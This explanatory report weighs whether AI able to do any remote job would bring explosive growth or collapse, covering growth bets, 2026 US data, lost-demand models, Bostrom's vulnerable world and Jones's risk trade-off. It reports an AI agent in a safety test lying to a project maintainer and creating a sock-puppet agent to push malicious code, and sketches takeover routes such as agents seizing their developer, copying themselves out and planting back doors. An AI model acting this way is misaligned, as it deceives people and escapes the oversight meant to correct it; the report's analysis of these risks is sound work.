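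Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when it takes a decade to get building permits. Barnett, however, needs a rise of only 30%. Caplan thinks the kind of ordinary rules that have held back nuclear power would also hold back AI. If so, growth could stay moderate without any law aimed at AI, which counts against (b). One reader replied that countries with such rules could lose out to countries without them. Barnett's position is close to (b), since he expects drastically faster growth unless people coordinate to slow it.

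A larger bet followed in August 2026, with terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet a total of $60,000 that US output per person, after inflation, would rise by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Ben Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them.

If *p* is the probability of 15% growth, the fast-growth side breaks even when its expected gain equals its expected loss:

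*p* × $240,000 = (1 − *p*) × $60,000

This gives *p* = 60,000/300,000, or 20%. MacAskill's side, which is betting on fast growth, would expect to gain $30,000 if the chance were 30% and to lose $30,000 if it were 10%. His side therefore probably puts the chance above 20%, and Moll's side probably puts it below.

Even that assumes a dollar is worth the same to the winners in every future. The stakes are adjusted for inflation but not for stock market growth. If money mattered half as much to MacAskill's side in a booming economy, they would need a 33% chance of winning to break even. The possibility of catastrophe lowers the break-even probability, because losing costs nothing if nobody survives to collect. Someone on their side who saw a 20% chance of such a catastrophe would break even with a 16% chance of winning.

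To meet the bet's threshold, output per person in some quarter must be 15% above the highest level reached in any quarter up to a year earlier. The bettors measure from the previous peak so that a recovery from a recession doesn't count. If output per person fell by just over 13% and then returned to its old level within a year, it would have grown by 15% without any new technology. They also agreed to count only human beings as people, because output per person could fall even while the economy boomed if official statistics ever included AI systems in the population.

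The bet can't test (a), because its result depends on when capable AI arrives as well as on what it does. Suppose one person thinks such AI has a 25% chance of arriving in time and, if it does, an 80% chance of bringing 15% growth. Another person puts those chances at 80% and 25%. Both put the overall chance of 15% growth at 20%, although they disagree about the effect of AI. The economists in the survey gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance. Even if they were certain that it would bring 15% growth, most would probably take Moll's side of the bet, unless they thought such AI was much more likely to arrive between 2031 and 2033.

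Moll's side wins if capable AI doesn't arrive, if it arrives and growth stays moderate, or if it causes a collapse. Of these outcomes, only the second would be evidence against (a), and the third would be evidence for it. A win for MacAskill's side would also be ambiguous, because growth in the extreme scenario from Anthropic's research institute would be enough to win the bet but is well short of explosive.

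A better test of the growth half of (a) would be a bet that is void unless AI that can do any remote job exists by an agreed date. A bet on collapse would not be useful, because the winners might be unable to collect if it happened.

### US growth in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so output rose by about 1.1% in the third quarter. For MacAskill's side to win the bet, output per person would need to rise by about 3.6% a quarter for four quarters in a row.

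One strong quarter is weak evidence of the trend. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that growth had been 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%, nearly a percentage point lower than the second. The economist Menzie Chinn cites a running estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (2026).

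AI clearly contributed to the growth, but largely because companies were building the infrastructure for it. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the first estimate. A new data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, before its chips have done any useful work. But chip imports also surged, which reduced growth, and housing investment fell as data centres crowded out home building.

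Productivity is a better sign of whether AI is already letting people produce more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that output per hour was 2.4% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. It has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. AI may have helped productivity recover from a weak decade, but these figures don't separate its effect from those of other causes.

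The figures show that today's AI has not yet produced an unprecedented boom. They can't show how AI that can do any remote job would affect the economy, because no such AI exists yet. They also don't settle the bet, since growth could speed up abruptly after a few ordinary years, as it does in Cunningham's example of slow adoption.

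## How collapse could come: lost demand, loss of control, seizure of power

Even if AI that can do any remote job would not bring explosive growth, (a) still holds if it would probably lead to collapse. Writers describe three main ways collapse could happen. People who lose their wages might stop buying what the economy produces, AI systems might escape human control, or a small group might use AI to seize power. For each, it matters whether such AI would be enough to cause collapse, and whether collapse would follow unless someone made an unusual effort to prevent it.

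### Lost demand

In February 2026 US share prices dipped after an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" spread through Wall Street. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that no self-published work of fiction had ever helped cause a sell-off before. James Van Geelen, founder of the investment research firm Citrini, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah wrote the essay (Brady, 2026). It takes the form of a memo from June 2028, when AI agents have replaced huge numbers of office workers, who have stopped spending. Unemployment in the scenario is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38% (Fortune, 2026).

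Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom* reports that the scenario has a recession beginning in the second quarter of 2027, even though output per hour grows faster in the scenario than at any time since the 1950s. Van Geelen and Shah call the extra output "ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary households. Their preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, describes the essay as "a scenario, not a prediction".

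Even if all of this came true, it would not be a collapse. US unemployment reached 10% in 2009, after share prices had fallen by more than half, and the economy recovered. Unemployment is even higher in the extreme scenario from Anthropic's research institute, which is not a collapse either. The essay is relevant to (a) only if its downward spiral could continue for many years.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal based on economic data from early 2026, but those data can't show what would happen after AI had displaced most office workers. Johnson (2026), in *Will Agentic AI Actually Crash the Global Economy in 2 Years?*, has a better objection. Firms invest because they expect to sell something, so if customers disappeared, firms would stop buying AI. Johnson calls this a natural brake. It would slow automation but could make the slump worse, because the people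 who build data centres would lose their incomes too.

The economist Alex Imas, who joined Ben Moll in arguing against double-digit growth, has worked out when such a spiral could reduce output. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, he imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners. The workers catch fish and pick coconuts with the owners' nets and ladders, and spend all their wages on the two foods. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. When someone invents nets that work by themselves, the fishermen move to the coconut groves, fish becomes cheap and output rises. Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts. The workers now earn no wages, so they buy nothing. The island produces only the 200 items a day that the owners want, although its machines could produce 10,000.

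To turn this into a formula, Imas assumes that firms produce only what people will buy and that nobody invests. Output is then

Y = B/(1 − *m*)

B is baseline spending, which doesn't depend on income, and *m* is the share of each extra dollar of income that people spend. In Imas's example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Workers receive 60% of income, so *m* is 0.62. B is 38, so output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100. AI then cuts the workers' share of income to 5%, which lowers *m* to 0.235. Prices fall by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so B rises only to 40. Output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

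The amount wages can fall before output falls depends on how much more people buy when prices drop. With the same spending habits, the formula gives these limits.

| Rise in baseline spending | Output falls if labour's share of income drops below |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 5% (Imas's example) | 57% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 6% |

If baseline spending rose by a little more than 110%, output could not fall even if wages disappeared. In the example itself, a drop in labour's share from 60% to 56% would be enough to shrink output. Imas thinks labour's share would have to collapse for that to happen, but this is true only in the lower rows of the table.

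The formula's weakest assumption is that the owners don't invest their savings. When Imas adds investment, starting at 15% of output, that share would have to rise to more than half to make up for the lost wages. If it stays at 15%, output falls to about 37. A rate above half is extreme but not absurd, since China has invested more than 40% of its output for about two decades. Full automation would also make investment unusually productive, because robots could build more robots. But somebody must eventually want what the robots make, and interest rates may not be able to fall far enough for all the savings to be invested.

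Owners could also spend more themselves. In the example without investment, output would not fall if they spent 58 cents of each extra dollar instead of 20. People want only so much of a good like fish, but Imas expects AI to create new things to want, such as treatments that extend life. Rich people and governments already spend heavily on land, status and weapons, and their demand for these has no obvious limit.

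Transfers are the third remedy. To keep output from falling in the same example, a government would have to give workers about 52% of national income, which is more than US governments at all levels now spend in total. If investment also rose to 30% of output, transfers of about a third of national income would be enough. Imas prefers a public investment fund in which every citizen holds a stake they can't sell, and points to Alaska's Permanent Fund as a precedent. Such a fund wouldn't restrict what AI developers build, so if it worked, it would prevent a collapse without strict regulation, contrary to (b).

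Output could also shrink more slowly, because people save too little. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which people work when young and live off their savings when old. As software lasts longer, firms need fewer programmers, wages fall and the young save less, so the economy has less capital. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level, while capital shrinks by 65%. A 4% loss is far from a collapse, and each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments plenty of time to respond. With a high enough saving rate, people in the model are permanently better off.

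AI that can do only remote work resembles the island's self-operating nets. Displaced workers can still move to physical jobs, and in Anthropic's extreme scenario pay in those jobs rises by a third while total labour income hardly changes. If accountants lost their jobs faster than they could become electricians, that could cause a deep recession, but governments and central banks routinely fight recessions. For a collapse to last, machines would also have to take over physical work, and owners and governments would have to leave the resulting income unused for years. This is possible but unlikely to be the default outcome. Imas's own answer to whether AI will shrink the economy is "Probably not."

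### Christiano's coin flip

The strongest argument that AI would lead to collapse by default is about loss of control. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In lectures in Toronto that November, he defined an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and "call[ing] the shots". A person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one who tried to stop the US military. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

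A takeover in this sense would be a collapse even if everyone survived, because people would have lost control of society. Christiano also thinks it reasonably likely that many would die.

In Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He thought there was about a one in three chance that superintelligence would exist within a year if there was no slowdown. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and had recently seen AI systems produce hundreds of new mathematical results in about a month.

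These figures combine the chance that superintelligence arrives with its effects, while (a) concerns only the effects. If takeover requires superintelligence, a 10% risk of takeover and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence imply that superintelligence leads to takeover about 30% of the time. But the 10% includes scenarios with a slowdown and the one in three does not, so Christiano's figure for an unrestrained race must be higher. The three-year estimate is an even chance of takeover at full speed, including the cases in which superintelligence doesn't arrive in time, so the chance when it does arrive must be at least 50%. Full speed is close to what "default" means in (a), so on Christiano's numbers, loss of control would be roughly enough to establish (a) for superintelligence, whatever happened to growth.

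Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano's main near-term worry is that AI will do more and more of the work of developing AI. Improvements could then come faster than people can check them. Training also rewards a model for answers that score well, which is not the same as giving it its developers' goals. At the Toronto lectures, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, compared human supervision of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an adult.

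Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an example from Christiano of how this can go wrong today. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software project. When the project's human maintainer got in the way, the agent lied and set up a second agent to pose as a user and vouch for the code. The case is good evidence that a capable system can treat people as obstacles to a task. It is much weaker evidence about takeover, because the agent was pursuing a goal someone had assigned it, and nothing suggests that it sought power for any other purpose.

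According to Patel, Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while they are building it, since no single current method has better than even odds of working. When joining OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. Christiano wants developers to pause work on better training algorithms until they can prevent theft.

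### From remote-capable AI to superintelligence

AI that can do any remote job matches competent people but isn't superintelligent. Competent people don't overthrow governments by working remotely, so Christiano's argument applies to this AI only if it would soon lead to something stronger.

There is good reason to think it would, because nearly all AI research is remote work, so AI that can do any remote job could do the research that improves AI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction from AI for many years. The institute expects human-level AI to become superintelligent quickly, because computers that learn a task rarely stay at the level of the best people for long. In the board game Go, AI went in one year from never winning a match against professionals to never losing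 one. The institute concludes that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "the expected outcome is human extinction."

Go is a favourable example, since a program can play millions of games against itself and the result is always clear. Research on AI is harder to score, and large experiments need scarce chips. Ege Erdil, who helped build the case for explosive growth and now works at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of runaway improvement in software within three years at 10–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. They debate the point in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil doubts that AI running on a fixed stock of chips could improve itself by many orders of magnitude before progress stalled.

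Erdil's lower number is a forecast for three years, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so the number is compatible with (a). If chips and data must grow along with the software, superintelligence could still arrive, but later and with more warning. Patel identifies a separate disagreement that matters more for (a), about how AI systems would treat people if they vastly outnumbered us. Today's models mostly seem well-meaning. Anyone who expects that to last as models grow more capable can accept that superintelligence is coming and still think collapse unlikely.

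Kokotajlo's own position is also conditional. He expects people to lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, which is not the same as predicting that everyone will die.

### What computers could do without bodies

People exercise most economic and political power through messages, contracts, payments and orders, and AI that can do any remote job could handle all of these from a data centre. It could hire people for physical work without telling them what the work was for. The AI guidance that might let a displaced accountant wire a house could also let an untrained worker assemble equipment for an AI. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, outlines the route that worries Christiano. In this scenario, a large group of AI agents takes control of the company that built it, copies itself beyond the company's computers, gains control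 of infrastructure that depends on the internet, and eventually overthrows the government.

The last step is much harder than the others. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) draws on experience as a US Army company commander responsible for about $400 million of helicopters, drones and other equipment. Steckler writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with full control of the internet and the power grid. Soldiers guard such equipment, operate it by hand and mostly keep it offline. The US military also changes slowly, and used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. To win by force, an AI would have to take over the military's weapons, build its own, or persuade commanders not to fight. Steckler thinks each route depends on so many unlikely events that the worst outcomes are "improbable by default".

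This is a strong argument against a sudden military takeover by AI that can work only through a screen. But the three routes are alternatives, so only one has to succeed. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 27%. Persuading or threatening leaders is also a remote task, and floppy disks don't protect against it. Slow military procurement gives people time, but it may not prevent a takeover once robots and autonomous weapons are common. Steckler expects people to become more alert to the risk in that time, which is plausible, especially after an alarming accident.

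In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Kaveh (2026) similarly argues that extinction is unlikely to come soon, because moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time at any level of intelligence. He says forecasters often treat the world like a game of chess that the cleverer player always wins. In Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, physical embodiment also becomes the main bottleneck once human-level AI exists in data centres.

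Until robots can run mines, power stations and chip factories, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity. An AI is therefore unlikely to cause human extinction deliberately while people still do the physical work, though it might cause a catastrophe by accident. It could still take control during that time, because it could rule people while depending on them, as human rulers always have.

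Loss of control supports "collapse by default" only if AI that can do any remote job would soon become far more capable than people, developers would still lack a reliable way to control it, and nobody would stop it in time. Christiano and Bensinger's group believe all three would be true in an unrestrained race. Their reasons are serious, but no experiment has tested them on superintelligence, and their probabilities are judgments. For AI that stays near human level, loss of control is a real possibility but not the most likely outcome.

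### Losing influence step by step

People could also lose control without any AI rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that companies and governments serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does those jobs better and more cheaply, that need disappears. A firm that keeps human managers loses customers to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on human judgment falls behind its rivals. Firms that hardly depend on people can then lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made media can shift what voters want. Each step may look sensible, and output may grow throughout.

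Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument, which they call the intelligence curse. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues summarise it in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*. Rulers of some oil states can live off oil revenue, so they have little reason to educate their people or respect their freedoms. Rulers who could live off revenue from AI might have equally little reason to do either.

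Remote-capable AI would take this process a long way, since lawmaking, journalism, management and tax collection are largely remote work. But builders, nurses and soldiers could still refuse to work, and labour still receives 45% of income in Anthropic's extreme scenario, so people would keep much of their bargaining power until robots could do physical work too.

Competition alone could drive this slow route, without a technical failure or anyone intending harm, and in that respect it has a better claim to be a default than a sudden revolt. The weak point is the assumption that people have power only because others need their work. Pensioners produce little that governments depend on, yet they vote and governments court them. Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy. Believers in gradual disempowerment can answer that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and that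 pensioners live in societies where most other adults still work. Neither side can point to a society in which almost nobody's work was needed, so the argument establishes a tendency but not how strong it is.

It is also hard to say when this would count as collapse. If AI systems drafted every law but voters could still remove the government that passed them, people would have lost influence but not control. Output figures would not show whether people had lost control or only influence.

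### Seizure of power

People could also lose power to other people, rather than to machines as in the scenarios above. Amadori and colleagues, two of whom work at the campaign group ControlAI and two at the company Conjecture, sort expert opinion into three schools of thought. Believers in *dominance* expect the first country or company with superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Believers in *extinction* expect people to lose control of superintelligence. Believers in *replacement* expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the basic structure of economics and politics.

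The dominance view assumes that self-improving AI would turn a small lead into a large one. If one country is six months ahead of its rival and AI capability doubles every year on some measure, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. If self-improvement made capability grow thirtyfold a year, the same six months would make the leader more than five times as capable. The leader might then develop weapons or cyberattacks that could disarm its rivals at little cost.

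Theft could erase such a lead. Constantin reports Christiano's warning that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. Such poor security also makes it harder for a cautious developer to slow down.

A seizure of power could also happen inside a country. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence, perhaps an engineer who has inserted a secret back door, overrides the government. A human plotter would face fewer of Steckler's obstacles than an AI would, because a president or general can already give soldiers orders. Coups have often failed because soldiers and officials refused to take part. AI that can do any remote job could replace the officials, but a plotter would still need soldiers until robots could replace them too.

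Whether this would be a collapse depends partly on what "human control" means. If a dictator used AI to rule the world while output grew by 30% a year, a human would still be in control, so the outcome would count as explosive growth under (a). It would be a collapse if a war destroyed much of the population or economy, or if "human control" means control by people in general. Even under that broader meaning, the dominance view requires a large and lasting lead, AI that obeys its owner, and an owner willing to use it against everyone else. A seizure of power is a serious possibility, but the argument doesn't show that it is more likely than not.

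Experts disagree widely about the chance of extinction from loss of control. Amadori and colleagues reproduce estimates from 0%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to more than 95%, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to study the risk. Hinton and Christiano appear at 50%. These people were not a random sample and did not all answer the same question, so an average of their numbers would mean little. Many experts also fit more than one school in the classification. For example, someone can expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate the world if it keeps control of its AI, and expect extinction if it doesn't.

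### When growth and collapse overlap

Growth and collapse could happen together or one after the other. AI systems that had taken control from people might go on building factories and power stations, and gradual disempowerment could happen during the fastest boom in history. Or an economy might grow by 30% a year for five years, almost quadrupling in size, before its owners lost control of the machines that ran it.

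Claim (a) holds if either outcome or both occur, so its probability is the sum of their chances minus the chance of both. If a forecaster gives explosive growth a 40% chance, collapse a 30% chance and both a 20% chance, the chance of at least one is 50%, so (a) is not more likely than not. If the two could not happen together, the chance would be 70%. The people most worried about AI tend to expect growth and loss of control to have the same cause, so for them the overlap is large.

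In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill, who has bet on fast growth, and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to bring about a century's worth of technical progress within a few years. People would have to make a rapid series of decisions about new weapons, AI-backed dictatorship, resources in space and the treatment of digital minds. They might handle some of these well and others badly, and many of the results would be hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore reject the assumption, which some people make, that all is lost if superintelligence escapes control and that it will solve every other problem if it doesn't.

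They object to the idea that the future will be either wonderful or worthless. Their objection mostly doesn't affect (a), since a world with a cruel government can still have explosive growth. But it matters for anyone who treats growth as the good outcome and collapse as the only bad one.

A disaster can also be severe without causing a lasting collapse. Japan's output fell by about half at the end of the Second World War and regained its wartime peak about a decade later. An AI-assisted attack that did similar damage would be one of the worst events in modern history, but if the economy recovered and then grew by 3% a year, the result would be neither lasting collapse nor explosive growth.

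Moderate growth can also end in collapse. If AI brought a constant 2% annual risk of collapse, the chance of avoiding it for 35 years would be slightly less than half. Someone who expects a decade of moderate growth after remote-capable AI arrives may therefore still think collapse is more likely in the long run. Because (a) sets no time limit, the answer can depend on which one the reader assumes.

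## When strict control would be justified: Bostrom's and Jones's arguments

Even a small chance of collapse might justify giving up a great deal of growth, depending on how bad the collapse would be, how much growth people would lose, and whether the controls would themselves do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described the controls that a sufficiently dangerous technology would require. The economist Charles Jones has calculated how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth.

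### A vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Physics students would soon have worked out the method, and a few people would have used it. Governments might have had to confiscate window panes and search homes.

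Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes.
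- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives. Most care a good deal about their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis is broader than (a), since the black ball could be any technology. It also requires a higher probability than (a), which requires only that an extreme outcome be more likely than not.

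### Where AI might fit

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and AI that can do any remote job could contribute to each.

A Type-1 vulnerability ("easy nukes") exists when individuals can cause mass destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so if they could, which is over 8,000 people worldwide. AI could give each of them the help of an expert virologist or a team of hackers. Someone making a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skills. A hacker wouldn't, but would find it very hard to halve world output for ten years by hacking alone.

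In a Type-2a vulnerability ("safe first strike"), a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating. Bostrom's main example is a nuclear arms race in which whoever attacks first escapes retaliation. He also includes a race to superintelligence, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a more reckless rival. This type best fits AI that can do any remote job, since such AI could do much of the research that leads to superintelligence.

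A Type-2b vulnerability ("worse global warming") arises when many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Gradual disempowerment and lost demand both work this way, because each firm gains by replacing its workers and bears little of the harm. Bostrom suggests that half the world's population might take a harmful action for a private gain of less than 1% of income. Replacing staff with cheap AI could save a firm far more than that. But people could lose control of their governments without mass deaths or a fall in output, so this harm might not meet Bostrom's definition of devastation.

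A Type-0 vulnerability is an accident that would happen even if everyone cooperated. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. Developers of superintelligence could make a similar mistake even if they all agreed to wait for good test results, because the tests could miss a dangerous goal in the system.

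### Policing and global governance

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology because it would mean permanent stagnation, itself a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, but thinks this mostly buys time. Changing people's motives would help even less. Halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut Type-1 risk by only 5–10%, because one such person would be enough with some technologies, while others would take thousands.

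That leaves two general remedies. One is preventive policing good enough to stop almost any act of mass destruction before it happens. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and alert an officer to anything suspicious. If the system cost $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. It would have to be nearly perfect, because if 8,000 people were trying to release a pathogen that could kill billions, stopping 99.9% of them would still leave eight.

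The other remedy is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate on the most serious dangers. This matters more for a race to superintelligence, because a government that can watch all its citizens can still join the race. Bostrom allows that a single dominant superpower could play this role.

Bostrom thinks both remedies may have to be in place before the danger is obvious, because a surveillance system would take years to build, while a blogger could explain a new weapon to the world in an afternoon.

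Bostrom wants controls that would make it safe for technology to keep advancing, so neither remedy is strict regulation in the sense of (b). An authority that could prevent a reckless race might still allow explosive growth, and would need to hold AI back only until people knew how to build it safely.

### The danger of tyranny

Bostrom himself raises the objection that a state able to stop any plot could also stop any opposition. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone else. If a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, no other country would be left to show that a different system worked better. Even a surveillance system that officials promised to use only in emergencies would create what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on.

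AI strengthens the objection. Secret police forces used to need many officers and informers, some of whom might refuse to cooperate, but in Bostrom's example AI does most of the watching. Controls meant to prevent a collapse could therefore cause one, if collapse includes a lasting loss of control by people in general.

Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent bodies to approve any use of the system, and have it release only the information an official legitimately needs. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic, and that some risk of tyranny may be worth accepting to avoid a greater danger.

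The last reply depends entirely on how likely and how bad devastation and tyranny would be. Suppose controls would cut the chance of devastation from 10% to 2% but create a 5% chance of lasting tyranny. They would be worthwhile only if tyranny were less than 1.6 times as bad as devastation. If the chance of tyranny were 20%, tyranny would have to be less than 0.4 times as bad. Nobody knows these probabilities, and a tyranny that could never be overthrown might be almost as bad as extinction.

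The objection is much stronger against watching eight billion people than against inspecting the few companies that can build the most advanced AI. Limits aimed at a race to superintelligence could start with those companies. These limits would become more intrusive if advances in hardware and software let many more people build equally dangerous systems.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, would rather make society resilient, so that it can better prevent and absorb harm from any source. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write a fraudulent email. The AI can't tell whether the message is for fraud or marketing, so its developer can't reliably block such requests. But email filters and secure browsers can stop the attack no matter how the email was written. Similarly, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences,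 whether or not the customer used AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and costs keep falling. Restrictions would also concentrate the technology in a few companies, so one flaw in a popular model could expose everyone who relied on it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they add that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They expect governments that begin by licensing a few models to end up controlling what researchers may publish. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. After it dropped most of the restrictions, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

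Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence is from computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders used them too, and had the advantage of full access to their own systems. But this worked because defenders could fix the flaws they found. Bostrom's black balls include weapons that have no affordable defence, and cities have no such defence against hydrogen bombs. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that early computer worms let attackers get ahead for a time, and attackers could do far more harm in a similar period if their weapon were a pathogen.

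Resilience measures such as better email filters are even less effective against a race to superintelligence, because they don't give anyone a reason to stop racing. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, and expect developers to catch badly behaved systems in less important jobs before trusting them with more important ones. They concede that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models that anyone can download and modify, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing those proposals cautiously and being ready to change course.

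Other measures, such as screening DNA orders, reporting accidents and protecting whistleblowers, would help on almost any view of AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but suggests their policies may be right anyway, because slowing defenders is especially dangerous if AI is unlike earlier technologies. These measures need money and competent government, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the United States has done little so far. But the measures cost far less than holding back AI, so the case for strict regulation should be based on the risk that would remain after governments had adopted them.

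### Jones's trade-off

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject attempts to weigh AI's benefits against a probability of catastrophe, because nobody has a sound basis for estimating that probability. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) partly avoids this problem by asking how high the risk would have to be before a society should refuse the technology.

In his model, a society can adopt AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, but there is a probability δ that the AI immediately kills everyone. Let *U*₀ be the total well-being of present and future people without AI, and *U*₁ their total well-being if they adopt AI and survive. Being dead counts as zero. Adopting AI is worthwhile if

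(1 − δ) × *U*₁ > *U*₀

so the highest acceptable risk is

δ\* = 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁

The answer depends on how much people gain from extra consumption. Economists describe this with a number, γ, that also measures aversion to risk. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling. Jones bases the value of life on US data, in which a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption.

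With γ at 2, a person's well-being in a year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It is 6 today, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Jones discounts future well-being by 2% a year, half of which reflects a death rate of 1%. Adding up all future years gives

*U*₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

*U*₁ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. The table gives Jones's results for other cases, using 1.01 to represent logarithmic utility.

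| Aversion to risk (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With logarithmic utility, people should accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction for 10% annual growth. With γ at 2 or 3, they should refuse even a 5% chance. Jones (2025) explains in a set of slides that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television, but do need more years to enjoy what they have. Explosive growth hardly raises the acceptable risk, since the same formula with γ at 2 gives a maximum of 6.3% for growth of 30% a year.

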